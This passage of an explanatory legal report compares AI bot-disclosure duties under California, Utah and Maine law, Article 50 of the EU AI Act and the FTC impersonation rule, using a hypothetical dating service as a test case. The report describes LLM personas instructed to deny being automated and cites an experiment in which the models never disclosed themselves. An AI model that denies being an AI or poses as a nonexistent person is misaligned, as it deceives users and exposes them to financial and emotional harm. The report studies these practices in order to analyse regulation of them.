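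The statute does not define a conspicuous notice. The law firm Verrill (2025) expects courts to borrow from the case law on privacy notices. It advises companies to use type at least as large as the surrounding text, not to hide the notice at the bottom of a pop-up box, and to give it at the start of an outbound phone call. JDI's "VC" logo would not meet this standard. Maine's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, and consumers can also sue.

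### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 places some duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and offers it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, a company or person using the system professionally. A dating service that builds its own personas is both. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who must do what, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed one of the dates days before the duties began.

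| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

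The amendment postponed only the marking of content by older systems. A chatbot released in 2024 has therefore had to identify itself since August.

The first duty applies to AI systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange directly with natural persons. People must be told from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The Commission reads that exception narrowly and judges it from the standpoint of an average, reasonably observant person.

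These conditions exclude much of what operators have done. The Commission does not treat "automated responses" as a two-way exchange, so the duty probably would not cover Ashley Madison's list of openers. It probably would not cover a scam worker who pastes ChatGPT's replies into a chat either, because a human relays the messages between the AI and the target. Operators in either case could still break European consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices in general.

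The duty to label deepfakes may also cover romance and advertising personas. The Commission's definition includes depictions of a person who never existed, as long as such a person plausibly could. Realistic AI pictures of an invented woman on a dating profile would probably qualify, as would videos of an invented customer like Doublespeed's Chloe Davis. Viewers must see the label when they first encounter the picture or video, and a hidden digital mark is not enough.

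National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility when one company provides both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A studio that built its personas on another company's model would normally face a national authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

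The main differences between the general duties are these:

| | California bot law | Utah | Maine | EU, telling people about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the operator must give notice | When silence would be part of a deliberate deception | When a customer clearly asks | When a reasonable consumer might be misled | At the start of the first interaction |
| Must the authority prove intent? | Yes | No | No | No |
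| Fixed scripts | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Highest penalty | $2,500 per violation | $2,500 per violation | $1,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### The FTC's rule on impersonation

A rule from the FTC (2024) has prohibited impersonating governments, businesses and their officials or agents since 1 April 2024. It applies equally to bots, emails and people on the telephone, and does not require bots to say they are bots. It lets the agency go straight to federal court for refunds and civil penalties, which a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had made harder.

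The rule would cover some bots. In 2016, Tinder spammers sent men to websites that copied Tinder's logo and promised to verify them. Anyone doing that today would be impersonating a business. The rule would not cover a bot that claims only to be a lonely woman nearby, because it impersonates neither a business nor a government.

That gap leaves out a large share of the money. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to the FTC. Business impersonators took nearly $1 billion of it and government impersonators about $920 million. Romance scams probably account for most of the remaining $1.6 billion or so. The FTC counts them in the same category and recorded $1.48 billion in losses to them.

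On 1 March 2024, the FTC proposed to close the gap and asked for public comment. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would have added a ban on impersonating individuals, including fictitious people. The FTC also asked whether a company, such as the owner of an AI platform, should be liable if it knew or had reason to know that a customer was using its product for harmful impersonation.

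Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, supported the extension. Its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* cite virtual influencers and fake profiles on dating apps, and record that the group spoke at a hearing on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. No final rule seems to have followed. The FTC's decision in December 2025 to set aside its order against the AI writing tool Rytr also makes the agency less likely to pursue makers of AI tools.

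In September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether the rule should address online platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams. McDermott (2026) explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* that the agency is considering new requirements for platforms whose advertising systems help such scams reach consumers. The proposal is at an early stage, and a rule about advertisements would do little about a bot that matches with somebody on a dating app.

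### How often authorities have used these laws

The FTC had brought a dozen actions under the impersonation rule by June 2026 and obtained more than $70 million in redress, about 2% of one year's reported losses to imposter scams. The agency named six of the cases, which concern tax help, health insurance, debt and money-making schemes, and described none of them as involving bots.

No comparable count seems to exist for the California, Utah and Maine laws or for Article 50, so the number of actions under them is unknown. California cases would be hard to count because prosecutors bring them under the Unfair Competition Law together with other claims. Article 50 has applied only since August 2026, so there has been little time for an investigation to lead to a fine.

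### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and required the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies to AI. Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that the FTC published a draft and took comments until 31 July 2026. Under the draft, a company could be deceiving users if it deliberately alters accurate AI output without telling them. The agency also examined possible conflicts with other rules.

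An executive order or a draft policy cannot repeal a state law. Only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling could displace the bot laws, and none seems to have done so yet. The FTC's theory also fits these laws badly, because it targets laws that force an AI system to give less accurate answers, and a notice that a chatbot is not human is accurate. A company might have a better chance arguing that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to make a statement, though courts have generally allowed states to require short factual disclosures in advertising.

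### One dating service under three sets of rules

Suppose a dating service sells message credits in California and France. An LLM writes every message from the service's female personas, and the operator has instructed it to deny being automated. The operator mentions "virtual profiles" in the terms of service but not in the chat window.

The FTC would have a strong claim of ordinary deception against the company despite the line in the terms of service, and it would not have to prove intent. But the company would probably face no civil penalty for a first offence, and the FTC would normally have to go through an administrative case before it could get refunds.

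**California's bot law.** The personas are bots, the users are in California, and the purpose is to sell credits. The instruction to deny being bots is strong evidence of intent. The hardest point to prove is deception about the content of the messages, because the operator could argue that a chat about music misled nobody about music. A prosecutor would answer that every message expressed the interest of a woman who does not exist. That seems the better argument. If a court counted one violation for each of 1,000 users, the penalty could reach $2.5 million.

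The 2018 bot law adds less than its penalty suggests, because California's Unfair Competition Law already allows the same $2,500 penalty for an ordinary fraudulent business practice, without proof of intent. For this service, the bot law mainly establishes that lying about being human matters and specifies what kind of notice would have prevented liability. The companion chatbot law would do more to help the case against the service, since users could sue over the missing notice whether or not the operator meant to deceive them.

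The dating company is the provider under Article 50 because it offers the service under its own name. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so the disclosure duty does not pass to the company that trained the LLM merely because the personas use it. The personas hold direct, two-way conversations with people, and nothing makes it obvious that they are artificial.

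The company therefore breaks the law with its first message, even if the persona never denies being a bot and the user never pays. A regulator could establish the breach by opening an account and reading the chat. The maximum fine would be €300,000 for a small company with a turnover of €10 million, and €30 million for a large company with a turnover of €1 billion. The fine would not go to the users, who would need other consumer laws to get their money back.

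If the LLM only suggests replies and a paid worker taps one to send it, Article 50's notice duty does not apply, because the AI does not communicate directly. California's bot law probably does not apply either. *Puppets or partners?* warned about this loophole. The ordinary deception claim barely changes if the worker is posing as an invented woman.

### The dispute over disclosure duties

Supporters argue that customers should not have to work out whether they are talking to a bot. The European Commission says that AI interactions are increasingly hard to tell from human ones, and links this to fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Representative Kuhn, the bill's sponsor, called disclosure "a common-sense approach", according to the Maine House Democrats. A fixed disclosure rule is also easier to follow than a general ban on deception, because a company knows in advance what it must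 display and when.

The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model state law from the campaign group Fairplay, would require companies to make clear that their chatbots are not people and let users sue companies that don't. This could help someone who chatted with a bot for months but can't show a financial loss. It would help regulators less, since the FTC can already bring a deception case without proving a loss.

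*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019) reports an experiment on disclosure in sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Customers who did not know that the caller was a chatbot bought as often as those called by skilled salespeople. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. The result supports a duty to disclose, but it also gives dishonest operators a reason to ignore one. A dating service that sells the hope of meeting a woman could lose even more by disclosing its bots.

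Critics doubt that the laws deter scam compounds, which already risk prosecution for fraud and forced labour. A further $2,500 penalty is unlikely to change their behaviour. The models' own safeguards are not a dependable substitute, since they never made the AI disclose itself in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

Operators abroad are also hard to punish. Article 50 covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties. But it can inspect premises only inside the EU, and a studio in China with no European office could ignore the penalties. Authorities would then depend on app stores and payment companies, which can cut the service off from its European customers.

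The free-speech objection is about how to identify undisclosed bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed an early version of California's bill that would have required platforms to act on users' reports of bots. The group feared that people would report their opponents, who would then have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. Legislators removed that requirement. The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo raised a similar concern in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019).

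The objection is strongest on social networks, where a detector with even a small error rate flags many real people. It is much weaker for a company that runs its own dating app or sales chatbot, because an inspector can demand the company's records without identifying any customer. But the inspector still needs a reason to suspect the company, and for the 2026 dating apps that reason came from Anthropic's logs.
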